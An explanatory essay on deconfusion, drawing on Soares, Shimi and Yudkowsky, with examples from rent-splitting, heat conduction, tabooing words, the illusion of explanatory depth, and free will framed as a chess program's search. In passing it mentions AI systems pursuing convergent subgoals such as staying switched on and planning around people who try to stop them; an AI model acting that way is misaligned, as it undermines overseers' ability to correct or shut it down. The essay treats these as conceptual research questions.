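# Deconfusion: finding what one is confused about and resolving it

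## What is deconfusion, and where does the idea come from?

Deconfusion is the work of removing a confusion, so that a person can think and speak coherently about a topic. People are confused in this sense when their concepts on a topic do not fit together, rather than when they just lack a fact, and they say incoherent things without noticing. The word comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and in particular from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked mostly on the mathematical side of that problem. People now use the word more widely. LessWrong's *Deconfusion*, a topic page on the web forum where much of this discussion takes place, distinguishes a narrow sense (a branch of alignment research) from a broad one that covers any domain, and it lists posts on topics from strategy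 (2019) to ethics (2023).

The best-known definition comes from a 2018 research update by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. He described deconfusion as something like making yourself able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Several MIRI staff wrote the update together, but Soares says in a footnote that he endorses all of it and that much of the wording is his. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already been writing for a decade about noticing confusion and dissolving questions. Another footnote cites an earlier essay on AI policy careers, in which Carrick Flynn called a similar kind of work "disentanglement research".

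Soares's examples are remarks from 1998, when conversations about the dangers of very capable AI tended to go in circles. Some people suggested that intelligence was an incoherent concept, or said that the economy was already superintelligent. Others argued that an AI smart enough to kill everyone would also be smart enough to see that doing so isn't good, or that nothing can be dangerously smarter than a human because humans are Turing-complete (able, given enough time and memory, to carry out any computation). People also said that we could just unplug the AI.

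He does not explain what is wrong with each one. The remark about Turing-completeness is probably the clearest example of the pattern, because it moves from what a person could eventually compute to what a person can do in time for it to matter. Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper could work through a chess program's calculations by hand, but would run out of time long before finding a first move.

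Other items on the list look less like confusions. "We could just unplug it" is a coherent prediction, though perhaps a false one. The remark about the AI that sees what is good rests on the view that anyone who clearly understands what is good will be moved by it, and some philosophers hold that view deliberately. Calling an opponent confused is easier than showing that he is wrong, and a word like "deconfusion" makes it more tempting to do so.

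Soares also holds that people can pass deconfusion on to others. By 2018, a fourteen-year-old could avoid the confusions of 1998 by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, much as a student today can think about infinity more coherently than the best mathematicians of 1700. He adds that machine learning researchers began to take AI risk seriously only after the main people raising the concern had clarified their concepts. That order of events may be right, but machine learning also improved enormously over those years, which would have drawn attention to the risks even if the arguments had stayed confused.

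### What the clarity is for

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, proposed a second definition in 2021. He defines deconfusion as the process of dissolving a confusion by reducing the topic to ideas that are better understood, with an application in mind. This definition describes a method, whereas Soares describes an ability that one ends up with. Shimi calls the product a handle because people can take hold of it, criticize it and change it.

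The application is the purpose for which someone wants to clarify the concept. Shimi requires one because he doesn't think deconfusion is a search for a concept's essence. Most concepts can be made precise in several ways, and without a purpose there is no way to choose between them or to know when to stop. A list of examples may be clear enough for one purpose, while another needs a full formalization in mathematics or code.

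Shimi learned this partly from his own mistake. He was studying goal-directedness, the property of a system that is really trying to achieve something, and had argued that researchers should start from philosophical intuitions about goals and set aside the arguments that use the concept. His *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021) retracts that advice. Setting the applications aside had led him into tangents whose relevance he could not check and had made him miss whole lines of research.

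The post then shows how applications constrain a definition. Many arguments about AI risk involve convergent subgoals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, which serve almost any further goal. If goal-directedness is to explain these subgoals, then any system that could develop them must count as highly goal-directed. High goal-directedness is therefore necessary for convergent subgoals, but perhaps not sufficient. Researchers also tend to model a system with a goal as one that acts optimally, but nobody builds such systems for real tasks. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, falls short of perfect play. A useful definition of goal-directedness therefore can't require perfect performance. It has to cover merely competent systems, and even an average chess player, but still exclude some systems, because a category that includes everything is useless.

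Early readers complained to Shimi that some deconfusion has no application. He answered that anything can count as one, curiosity included. This saves the definition at some cost, since a requirement that curiosity can meet rules nothing out. Shimi more or less accepts that: he says that he is making explicit something that was always there, and adds no constraint. So the advice has force only where the application is specific, as it was with goal-directedness. (He also declined to call his account a definition proper, on the ground that it had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.)

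Some people use the word with nearly the opposite emphasis. Dovetail is a group that works on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what reasoning, deciding and having goals are, done with AI alignment in view. According to its wiki entry *Deconfusion*, people often contrast deconfusion with research towards practical application, and agent foundations researchers tend to think that robust applications will have to wait for deeper deconfusion. Much of this disagreement seems to be verbal, since Dovetail is discussing which work comes first and Shimi is discussing what guides it. Even an application decades away can help researchers eliminate bad definitions today.

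### Confusion and the states that resemble it

Suppose two people share a rented flat. If one of them doesn't know which day the rent is due, she lacks a fact that she can look up in the lease. If she doesn't know whether the landlord will renew the lease, she is uncertain, but she understands both possibilities. She can assign a probability to each and revise it if he stops answering emails. In both cases, she knows what an answer would look like before she has it.

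Now the landlord complains that in five years he has paid about 64,000 on a mortgage of 200,000 and owes only about 16,000 less than when he started. This is normal for a thirty-year loan at 5 per cent. Each month the lender charges interest on the unpaid balance, which at first is nearly the whole sum, so about 830 of the early monthly payments of about 1,070 is interest and only the rest reduces the debt. To a tenant who has never looked at how loans work, the landlord's figures sound like fraud. The explanation is already known, but the tenant is at an inferential distance from it. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts that one person must share before another can follow the point.

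In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist who has learned the history of science from Newton to Einstein immediately sees why this is a strong argument. A layperson finds it only mildly interesting, and the layperson and the biologist each come away thinking the other is a bit dim. Yudkowsky concludes that an argument has to start from what the audience already accepts. He conjectures, without testing the idea, that people forget this because hunter-gatherers lived in small bands where everyone shared the same background, so someone who found a new oasis only had to say where it was.

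Confusion is different again. The two tenants try to work out a fair way to split the rent. One of them says that equal shares are fair because they are equals. Then she says it's only fair that she pays less because her room is smaller, and a little later that her flatmate earns twice as much as she does. Each remark sounds reasonable, but they imply different splits, and she hasn't noticed that she has changed what she means by "fair". Shimi counts this unnoticed shift as a typical form of confusion. Reading the lease or gathering more evidence about the landlord won't help her until she can say which question she is asking.

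Inferential distance is the state people most easily mistake for confusion, because both feel like not understanding. Shimi distinguishes the two. Someone who owns a textbook that answers every question still has to study it, and he doesn't expect deconfusion to remove that difficulty. Soares draws the line differently, counting his childhood muddle about infinity as confusion even though mathematicians had resolved the matter long before he was born. One way to reconcile them is to look at what the person already believes. The tenant puzzled by the mortgage is missing knowledge, whereas a child who wants to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation has a concept that fails when he uses it, so his teacher has to correct that concept as well as teach him something new.

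### Why start with the confusion

Soares supplies most of the pieces of an argument for looking for confusions first, though he doesn't set it out in steps. It goes roughly like this:

1. To solve a problem, people need some way to tell a solution from a failure.
2. If the central concept of the problem shifts its meaning, or makes demands that conflict, they have no such way.
3. So nobody can solve the problem as it stands, and somebody has to pose it again.
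4. To pose it again, one has to know which concept is failing and where.
5. Once someone has stated the problem precisely, known methods often apply to it, or part of it turns out never to have been a problem.

This is why Soares says that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He gives the example of the game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Nobody needs to fear that these will take over the world, even on implausibly powerful computers, and part of the reason seems to be that they reason only about a board, whereas the worrying systems would reason about the real world. It is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It might mean that the possibilities the system considers include reality itself, in literal detail, but this would exclude ancient humans, who reasoned perfectly well without any idea that physical equations describe the universe. It might instead mean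 that the system builds small internal representations of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a representation and a chessboard doesn't. Soares has no answer, but he has identified what anyone writing a safety rule for "systems that reason about the real world" would need to clarify.

Soares also believes that some deconfusions have to wait until others have matured. If he is right, adding people at the end cannot speed the work up much, which is a reason to begin early.

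"Half the battle" is a figure of speech that Soares doesn't support with any measurement. The first step of his argument is the weakest, and he gives a counterexample himself. Evolution produced human intelligence with no model to guide it, and he thinks AI developers could reach general intelligence the same way, by hill-climbing (keeping whatever change improves the results). He worries that they may therefore build something they don't understand. But his concession applies well beyond AI. Where feedback comes quickly and failures do little harm, people can get a long way with concepts that would not hold up under much questioning, as bakers did by making good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

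The argument also doesn't fit problems that are clear but hard. Fermat claimed in the 1630s that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the claim, but mathematicians didn't prove it until the 1990s, so naming the problem was a very small part of solving it. Clearer concepts won't help a town that can't afford new water pipes. And the two tenants might agree exactly on what fairness is and still quarrel because each wants to pay less. Shimi likewise leaves most ordinary science, and problem solving as such, outside deconfusion.

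### Two routes

Suppose, though, that the tenants really are confused. They could resolve the confusion by borrowing a concept, theory or method that someone else has already worked out. For example, economists and mathematicians who study fair division call a division envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. Say the rent is 1,500 a month, and the larger room is worth 200 more than the smaller one to the first tenant but only 100 more to the second. If the first tenant takes the larger room for 825 and the second takes the smaller one for 675, neither would want to swap.

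Or they could reason from first principles, building an explanation from parts they already understand instead of relying on an existing account. They are sure that two identical rooms should cost the same and that a better room should cost more. So they ask how much more, and notice that with a gap under 100 both would want the large room, while with a gap over 200 neither would. With luck they arrive at much the same idea. Either way, they only want to divide one rent, so they don't need a general theory of justice. They still have to settle where between 100 and 200 the gap should fall, but they now know that this is a matter of bargaining.

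Neither Soares nor Shimi divides the work into borrowing and reasoning from first principles, though Shimi comes closest by distinguishing translation from language building. Translation links the confusing topic to a better-understood field, by anything from a loose analogy to an exact mathematical correspondence, and uses the work already done there. Language building means creating basic terms, which becomes necessary when attempts at a handle keep failing for lack of them. Borrowing is somewhat wider than translation because it also includes adopting a finished account of the same topic, as Soares did with infinity. Reasoning from first principles is wider than language building because sometimes the parts one already understands are enough, and no new terms are needed.

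## How do you find out that you are confused, and about what?

Before anyone can borrow or build a replacement concept, someone has to find the one that is failing. This is hard because a confused person can keep talking without noticing a problem, whereas someone who has forgotten a phone number knows at once that it is missing. The confused person's sentences are grammatical and other people nod, so nothing in the conversation shows that its main word means very little.

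### Explanations that forbid nothing

Yudkowsky's *Fake Explanations* (2007) retells the story of a physics instructor who puts a square metal plate next to a hot radiator, then turns it around before his students come in. When they touch it, the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. He asks them why, and some guess at air currents and others at strange metals in the plate, but none of them says "I don't know".

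According to a footnote, the story comes from an internet collection of science jokes, so it isn't evidence of how often real students do this. Yudkowsky uses it to ask what an explanation is for. Suppose a student stammers that it must be "because of heat conduction". If she would have said the same about a plate that was warm on the near side, the phrase hasn't helped her expect one result over the other.

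Some made-up numbers show how much harder this makes it for her to notice a trick. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the instructor has turned the plate, in which case the near side will certainly be cool. If she really uses the theory of heat conduction, she gives an undisturbed plate only a 0.1 per cent chance of being cool on the near side. When she feels that it is cool, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities from evidence) raises the probability of a trick from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. But if "heat conduction" would explain either result equally well, she gives the undisturbed plate a 50 per cent chance of being cool there. The probability of a trick then rises only to about 2 per cent, so she has almost no reason to suspect one.

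A reader who signed as Anonymous_Coward objected that heat conduction, unlike phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off), is a well-understood mechanism with equations that anyone can write down and test. That is true, and a student who offers the phrase has at least named the relevant part of physics. But if she wrote down the equations, she would find that they predict the opposite of what she felt. A nervous student can say "heat conduction" without any of the knowledge a physicist would express with it, so a person can't find her own confusions by checking whether her vocabulary is respectable.

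Yudkowsky's own embarrassment, described in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), was different, because he did have beliefs that ruled something out. A man in an internet chat room reported that a friend with sudden chest pains had called an ambulance. The paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. Yudkowsky remembered reading that ambulance crews in New York always had to take callers to the emergency room because the company could be sued for refusing, so the story should have been impossible. But he also remembered doctors staying calm about symptoms that had alarmed him, and he told the man that if the paramedics had said it was nothing, it must be nothing. The explanation "still felt a little forced". Later the man came back and said his friend had made the whole thing up.

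Yudkowsky concludes that he had all the information he needed, noticed the problem and then ignored it. He thinks the sense of a forced fit is one of the most important feelings a person can have, and wishes it were a siren instead of a quiet strain in the back of the mind. One incident, which he says he remembers imprecisely, can't show how often such a feeling is right, and true stories can feel forced too. But if the friend had really been ill, he could have died because the strained explanation was accepted, so there was good reason to question it whether or not the story was true.

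Yudkowsky's concepts of an ambulance and a chest pain were also sound. By confusion he means the feeling that something doesn't fit, which can come from a false report, a mistaken belief, or an incoherent concept. Deconfusion deals only with incoherent concepts. Since all three problems can feel the same, someone who notices the feeling still has to find out which one is causing it.

### Shimi's symptoms

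Shimi describes confusion in similar terms, as a nagging feeling without a crisp statement of what is wrong. He adds that a crisp statement would already be part of the deconfusion. To help people recognize the state earlier, he lists six forms that it takes. A shopper who cares about "natural" food could show all of them:

- Incoherence: he says that cooking makes food less natural, and a week later that nothing is more natural than home-baked bread.
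- Too many threads: the word makes him think of wild plants, old recipes, short lists of ingredients and good health, and he can't find a core that they share.
- Self motte-and-bailey: he maintains that natural food is healthier, meaning food that nobody has processed. When someone mentions poisonous mushrooms, he replies that by "natural" he only meant wholesome, and he doesn't notice the change.
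- Underdeterminacy: he is sure about apples and fizzy drinks, but his intuitions give out at tofu and at most of the other things in the shop.
- Cruxless disagreement: he and his sister argue about whether cheese is natural, and they never find the point on which their disagreement turns.
- Language inadequacy: he begins to suspect that "natural" and "artificial" divide food in the wrong places, and that adding one new word wouldn't help.

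The motte-and-bailey is named after a kind of castle, in which people live in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreat to a tower (the motte) when attacked. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim and the motte is a dull one that nobody disputes. Nicholas Shackel, the philosopher who coined the term, stressed on the blog Practical Ethics that different people saying different things is not in itself a fallacy. The shopper, however, makes both claims himself, and if he is thinking alone, no opponent will object when he switches between them.

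Shimi offers the list as examples to help people understand the idea. The symptoms aren't enough to diagnose confusion, because each can have another cause. Nobody knows exactly how many trees make a forest, but foresters can do their work without knowing. A person who contradicts what he said last week may have changed his mind, and the quarrel about cheese may really be about who does the shopping.

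### From unease to a written list

Once someone suspects a concept, the following steps can turn the suspicion into something more specific:

1. Write down the claim that caused the unease. Ban the suspect word and its synonyms, and state the claim again.
2. Demand a concrete case, with a particular object or person in it.
3. Look for two cases that the concept sorts wrongly, one that it lets in and shouldn't, and one that it keeps out and shouldn't.
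4. Write down the question that remains, next to the cases that raised it.

The idea of banning a word comes from Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008), which borrows it from the party game Taboo. A player there may have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using "sport", "bat" or "hit". Yudkowsky applies the rule to an old dispute in which Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says the fall causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says it causes no auditory experience, and they find that they can both be right. If "acoustic vibrations" causes trouble, Albert can ban that too and speak of pressure waves in a material medium, and then, if necessary, of the wave equation.

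Banning a word can also reveal a disagreement that the word was hiding. Yudkowsky guesses that if someone asked a group of futurists whether there would be artificial intelligence within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on agreeing. If they had to describe what they expected to see, without even the words "computers" or "think", they might turn out to expect quite different things.

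Yudkowsky says most philosophers would tell two people arguing about free will to define it. He would have them describe what they think people have or lack without saying "free will", "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" or "responsible", and without inventing a replacement word. The likely advantage over a definition is that people who have just defined a term usually go straight back to using it, with all its old associations. Yudkowsky reports that his method works far better than defining and takes more effort, but he offers no comparison. In a group version, *Taboo Wall*, whose instructions are tagged "Very Experimental", participants lose the use of more and more words as an open discussion goes on.

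Someone could keep banning words forever, so it is sensible to stop once the restated claim makes clear what one would expect to observe. The quickest way to check is to try a concrete case. Abstraction may be part of the problem. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work suggesting that people who think of an object abstractly may rate their knowledge of it more highly, because an abstract picture tends to hide the gaps in what they know.

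The shopper claimed that natural food is healthier. Without the word "natural", he might say that food is healthier the less people have altered it since it was growing. He then imagines a concrete case, a plate of raw kidney beans. They should be healthy by his restated claim, but they make people ill unless they are boiled first. Pasteurizing milk, on the other hand, alters it but makes it safer. He still doesn't know which alterations make food better or worse for people, but that is a question for a nutritionist, and he can now look up the facts he lacks.

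### A harder case

Soares left open the question of why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as reasoning about the real world when a chessboard doesn't. The steps are harder to apply to this question, and what follows is only one way to do it.

The ban has to cover "reasoning", "about" and "real world", as well as "model" and "representation", which could otherwise be used as substitutes. Without these words, we can still say that parts of AlphaGo change when a player puts down a stone, and that these parts determine its next move. None of the parts that affect the move change when it starts to rain or when a technician reaches for the power cable. In the hunter-gatherer's brain, some parts change with the movements of the deer, others with the weather or his neighbours' moods, and all of these affect what he does next. Described this way, the difference between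 AlphaGo and the hunter-gatherer looks more like one of degree.

Suppose the hunter avoids a certain grove because he believes an angry spirit lives there. A leopard killed two of his cousins in that grove. His belief is false, but it makes him act much as he would if he knew about the leopard. AlphaGo's record of the board, by contrast, is completely correct.

This case rules out accuracy as the test, because that test would include the Go program's model of the board and exclude the hunter's picture of the forest. Physical connection, meaning that a system senses its surroundings and acts on them, fails too. It would include a thermostat, which measures and heats a real room but worries nobody, and exclude a program with no sensors that might plan a burglary from a written description of the house. Having a place for anything that might happen is also not enough. This does separate the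 hunter, who can fit a stranger or an eclipse into his picture, if necessary by blaming the spirits, from a Go program, which cannot represent a flood. But it would also include a harmless stock-keeping program that can put anything in a category called "miscellaneous".

So several questions remain:

- How many kinds of event outside its task must a system respond to before it can plan around people who try to stop it?
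- Does it need a picture of itself, as the hunter has of his own body?
- If its picture is false, as the one with the spirits is, what makes that picture good enough to plan with?

Soares says that his own questions on the subject are probably confused, and these may be too. Two of them again use "picture", a synonym for "representation", so another round of banning words is needed. Still, researchers can now work on the questions one at a time, and the application helps to rank them. If the purpose is to decide which systems need safeguards, the question about planning around people matters most, and researchers could probably make some progress on it without settling the others.

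### What happens when people try to explain

Soares distrusts his own concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" because, if someone pushed him to explain them, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. Psychologists have used a similar test since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do, and they often discover this when they try to explain. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, expects that most people on the street would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but would fall silent or stammer if asked for the steps.

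*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes the original design. Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to cause the next, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

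The ratings fell after the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, and found that people overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise report that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of causal mechanisms. If the ratings fell only because people tend to give lower ratings the second time, the ratings for capitals and film plots should have fallen just as far.

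One proposed cause of the illusion resembles the shopper's trouble with "natural". *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. So when a psychologist asks how a device works, people who know how to operate it may answer the easier question of how to use it. If this is right, part of the illusion comes from a word with two meanings, and removing "work" and "understand" from the question should reduce it.

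These experiments mostly concern missing knowledge, though. Someone who can't explain how a zipper works usually doesn't have an incoherent concept of zippers and would understand a diagram in a minute. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that even scientific explanations are always incomplete because the world is too complex to explain fully. So a gap in an explanation can't by itself be a sign of confusion. Inconsistencies are closer to confusion, and Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, says that lay explanations are often full of them as well as gaps. But the standard task asks people for a single rating, which can fall for either reason.

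Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, moved the task from household objects to policies such as a national flat tax. After participants explained step by step how a policy would work, they claimed to understand it less and took more moderate positions on it. Participants who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not become more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) reported three preregistered replications in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Their participants also reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

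The four steps rely only on the part that survived, since their aim is only to find the fault. It makes sense that people did not change their views. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, observes that people cope with their sketchy knowledge partly by relying on others who know more. A voter may favour a flat tax because she trusts certain economists, and she still has that reason after failing to explain the tax. The contrast with listing reasons is still a useful warning for anyone examining a suspect concept, because it is easy to write a page of arguments for a view without saying how anything works.

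More awkwardly for the procedure, Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one device also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other devices. Their 240 participants rated six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again, whereas the standard task would have asked again only about the one they had explained. Two further experiments added a comparison group that explained nothing, and explaining still lowered people's ratings of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for example, participants said they knew less about how snow forms. An unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson (2015) had found the same effect with policies, though without a comparison group. The uneven group sizes suggest that some people who had to explain something dropped out, which could have left a more introspective sample. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller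 in the experiment where more people dropped out.

They see a practical use for this, since a person who has just failed to explain something harmless may hold other opinions less tightly, without anyone having to tell him he is wrong. But a loss of confidence that spreads from zippers to snow doesn't help him locate a particular confusion, and it may even make him doubt sound concepts. This is a good reason to write everything down. He has found something if he can produce the sentence that failed and the case it failed on. Feeling less sure of himself isn't enough to show that.

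None of these experiments had people ban a word, look for cases that a concept sorts wrongly, or write down the question that remained. A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit people who share a well-documented confusion, then give half of them the four steps and the other half the same amount of time to think. Judges who don't know who was in which group would then decide whose lists contain the real fault.

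## When should a question be dissolved instead of answered?

Some of the questions that a confusion leaves behind can simply be answered. If the shopper asks which ways of altering food make people ill, a nutritionist can tell him. But if he asks whether cheese is *really* natural, she can describe everything that happens to milk in a dairy and he may still want to know. Yudkowsky thinks that people should stop trying to answer some questions and instead work out how their minds came to ask them. Dissolving a question means explaining how it arose so fully that nothing is left to ask.

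### What counts as dissolving

Philosophers, according to Yudkowsky's *Dissolving the Question* (2008), have a dangerous instinct to answer whatever someone asks them. Given "Do we have free will?", they collect arguments and conclude yes or no. More careful ones define "free will" exactly and then ask again. Others argue that the notion contradicts itself or has no testable consequences, and reject the question. Yudkowsky isn't satisfied even if they are right. People still think that they have free will, and something in their heads makes them think so. Anyone who rejects free will has to explain that too. (Ludwig Wittgenstein had also wanted to make philosophical problems disappear, mainly by looking at how people use words.)

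To dissolve a question, Yudkowsky requires an explanation of *how* the confusion arises, in steps that are not themselves confusing. Albert and Barry argued about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a deserted forest. Once they stopped using the word "sound", they found that they agreed about everything observable, which shows *that* their argument was confused. Someone might add that humans evolved an instinct to argue about words because people who called such arguments pointless looked as if they had conceded and lost status. If true, that would explain *why* the confusion exists, but not what goes on in Albert's head when he feels sure that the tree made a sound.

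He makes the same complaint about the idea that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more cheerful and so left more descendants. In this story the belief simply appears and then spreads. Saying that some algorithm in the brain produces the belief doesn't help either. Yudkowsky and Nesov write in *How An Algorithm Feels* that this "might as well be magic" unless someone goes through the algorithm step by step.

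This standard is demanding, and Yudkowsky admits that finding a plausible mechanism is much harder than refuting a mistake. He thinks people who have a proof but no mechanism should say so and keep working, and he doesn't consider the work finished while any vague dissatisfaction remains.

### Asking why one believes it

Yudkowsky calls some questions "wrong questions". An easy example from *Thou Art Physics* (2008) is whether your hand picks something up or your fingers, thumb and palm do. This question troubles nobody, because the hand is obviously just those parts. Harder wrong questions seem unanswerable, in that people can't imagine what an answer would look like.

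For such questions, *Righting a Wrong Question* (2008) recommends replacing "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I *think* I have free will?" The original question has no answer if free will doesn't exist, but the reworded one still does, because something caused the belief.

Yudkowsky traces the causes of his belief that he is wearing socks. He believes it because he sees them, and he sees them because they are on his feet, reflecting light into his eyes. The socks are among the causes of the belief, so the belief is sound. A traveller who sees a lake in the desert can trace his belief in the same way. Hot air near the ground bends light from the sky so that it reaches his eyes from below, and his brain mistakes the bright patch for water, so no lake is among the causes of his belief.

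The method is therefore useful to someone who doesn't know whether his question is confused, since he can ask the second question either way. But "I believe in free will because I have it" isn't a sufficient answer. He would have to say what in his brain detects free will and how the detector works, as an optician could for the socks.

One reader complained that Yudkowsky hadn't met this demand himself, because he had skipped the step in which a brain recognizes a sock regardless of its colour or orientation. This was a large gap in 2008, but nobody doubted that an ordinary mechanism would fill it. Yudkowsky asks only for steps that don't confuse us, and we can accept those before science has explained them.

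Another difficulty is that tracing a belief works best for things that can cause beliefs. Suppose a girl believes that 7 is a prime number because she tried dividing it by each number from 2 to 6 and always got a remainder. The number 7 didn't cause her belief, but the belief is justified because her calculation was reliable. So if the thing someone believes in played no part in causing his belief, he has a reason to doubt the belief but no proof that it is wrong.

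### The falling tree and the spare unit

*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008) uses an imaginary factory job to explain why Albert and Barry thought there was anything to argue about. Workers sort objects from a conveyor belt into furry, blue, egg-shaped ones, called bleggs, and smooth red cubes, called rubes. They go into different bins because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. Nearly all bleggs also glow faintly in the dark. But about 2 per cent of the blue eggs contain palladium.

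Suppose a worker picks up one of these odd eggs, and a colleague asks whether it is a blegg. He should say no if she wants to know which bin it belongs in, and yes if she wants to know whether it will glow. Once he has cut it open and checked whether it glows in the dark, he has nothing more to find out, but he may still wonder whether it is *really* a blegg.

Yudkowsky draws two networks that could do the sorting. In the first, every feature is linked to every other, so blueness directly raises the expectation of vanadium. This takes ten links for five features and 190 for twenty. In the second, each feature is linked only to a central unit that stands for the category, so five features need five links and twenty need twenty. Blue colour and an egg shape switch on the central unit, which then raises the expectation of vanadium. The second network is faster and uses fewer resources, but a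 worker can't observe anything that corresponds to its central unit. Once he has observed every feature, everything in the first network is settled, but the central unit of the second can still be on or off. Yudkowsky suggests that the leftover question is what this unsettled unit feels like from the inside.

Some made-up numbers show how this could produce the argument about the tree. Suppose that each man has a unit for "sound", which takes input from two features, vibrating air and somebody hearing it, and switches on when the total exceeds 0.5. For Albert, vibrating air adds 0.7 and hearing adds 0.3. For Barry, the numbers are reversed. In an ordinary forest both features are present, so each man's total is 1 and they agree that there is a sound. They could agree about such cases for years without discovering that their units differ. In the deserted forest the air vibrates but nobody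 hears it, so Albert's total is 0.7 and Barry's is 0.3. Only Albert's unit switches on, so they disagree about whether there is a sound, and each thinks he is describing the tree.

This explains why the quarrel starts only when features that usually go together occur without each other, and why further facts about the tree don't end it. It also fits Yudkowsky's other example, Pluto. Astronomers know its orbit, shape and mass, but people still argue about whether it is a planet.

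Yudkowsky offers the network as a metaphor and says that human neurobiology is surely far more complex. He claims only that the second network is a better candidate than the first for something vaguely like a brain. So he has shown how a mind *could* come to ask the question when there is no fact left to find, but not that human minds work this way. This hardly matters for the tree, because Albert and Barry already agree on all the facts. It matters more when people disagree about whether any facts are missing.

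### A chess program that could have moved its knight

Free will is a harder case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* describes it as the capacity that lets people control their actions, but notes that its nature is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism, roughly, as the view that the laws of nature cover everything and leave nothing to chance. If determinism is true, the state of the world last week already settled what a person ate for breakfast today, so it seems she couldn't have eaten anything else, even though she felt free to choose.

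Yudkowsky asked his readers, as homework, to describe the mental steps that lead people to argue about free will, rather than to argue about whether it exists or is compatible with determinism. His own solution, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starts from early AI planning programs, which searched for a chain of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had used chess programs to make a similar point. Suppose such a program's only legal moves are to take a pawn, retreat its knight or give up its queen.

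1. The program lists the three moves.
2. It calculates what would probably follow if it took the pawn, and gives the resulting position a score of, say, +1.
3. It does the same for the other two moves, which score 0 and −9.
4. It compares the scores and takes the pawn.

The program involves no randomness, so in the same position it will take the pawn every time. Yet it has to treat all three moves as open until the search is over. Its programmers couldn't save time by having it calculate only the move it was always going to make, because it finds that move by searching.

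McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, puts the idea into logical notation. He writes Result(*a*, *s*) for the situation that follows if someone does action *a* in situation *s*. This function covers every available action and doesn't specify which one will occur. A second rule makes the choice:

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the actor prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

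His example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave John with 2 million dollars and another with 1 million, so we can deduce that he will take the first action. The alternatives belong to the first part of the theory and the certainty about what he will do belongs to the second, and the two don't conflict.

The program could have retreated its knight, if "could" means that the move was legal and that the program would have made it if that move had scored highest. It is also true that, with this code and this position, the program was never going to make that move. Yudkowsky says the same of a man on a cliff who doesn't want to die. The man could jump if he chose to, but it may be physically impossible for him to choose to.

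According to Yudkowsky, human brains also run a search that marks many actions as reachable, and people mistake these marks for facts about the world. When they hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that every action except one is impossible, in the way a perpetual motion machine is impossible. This conflicts with the search, which has marked many actions as reachable. The word "could" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. "I could have a heart attack at any time" is about probability, while "I could eat that banana at any time" is about what would happen if the speaker wanted to.

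In a blog post, *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), the computer scientist David McAllester gave a short version of the chess argument. A reader who signed as Homin objected that a thrown rock would have free will too, since it has the "option" of going left or right, and its speed and angle "choose" for it. McCarthy's version can be defended against this objection because his test concerns what happens inside the system, and no part of a rock works out where it would land if it went the other way. Some chess programs also fail the test, however well they play. Ken Thompson built programs for endings with five or fewer pieces that look up each move in a table and never compare consequences.

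The test also gives researchers a way to investigate part of an old dispute. McCarthy imagines an ape with a lever that sends a treat through six baffles, which deflect it to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If an ape learned from 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, it would presumably be working out the consequences in advance.

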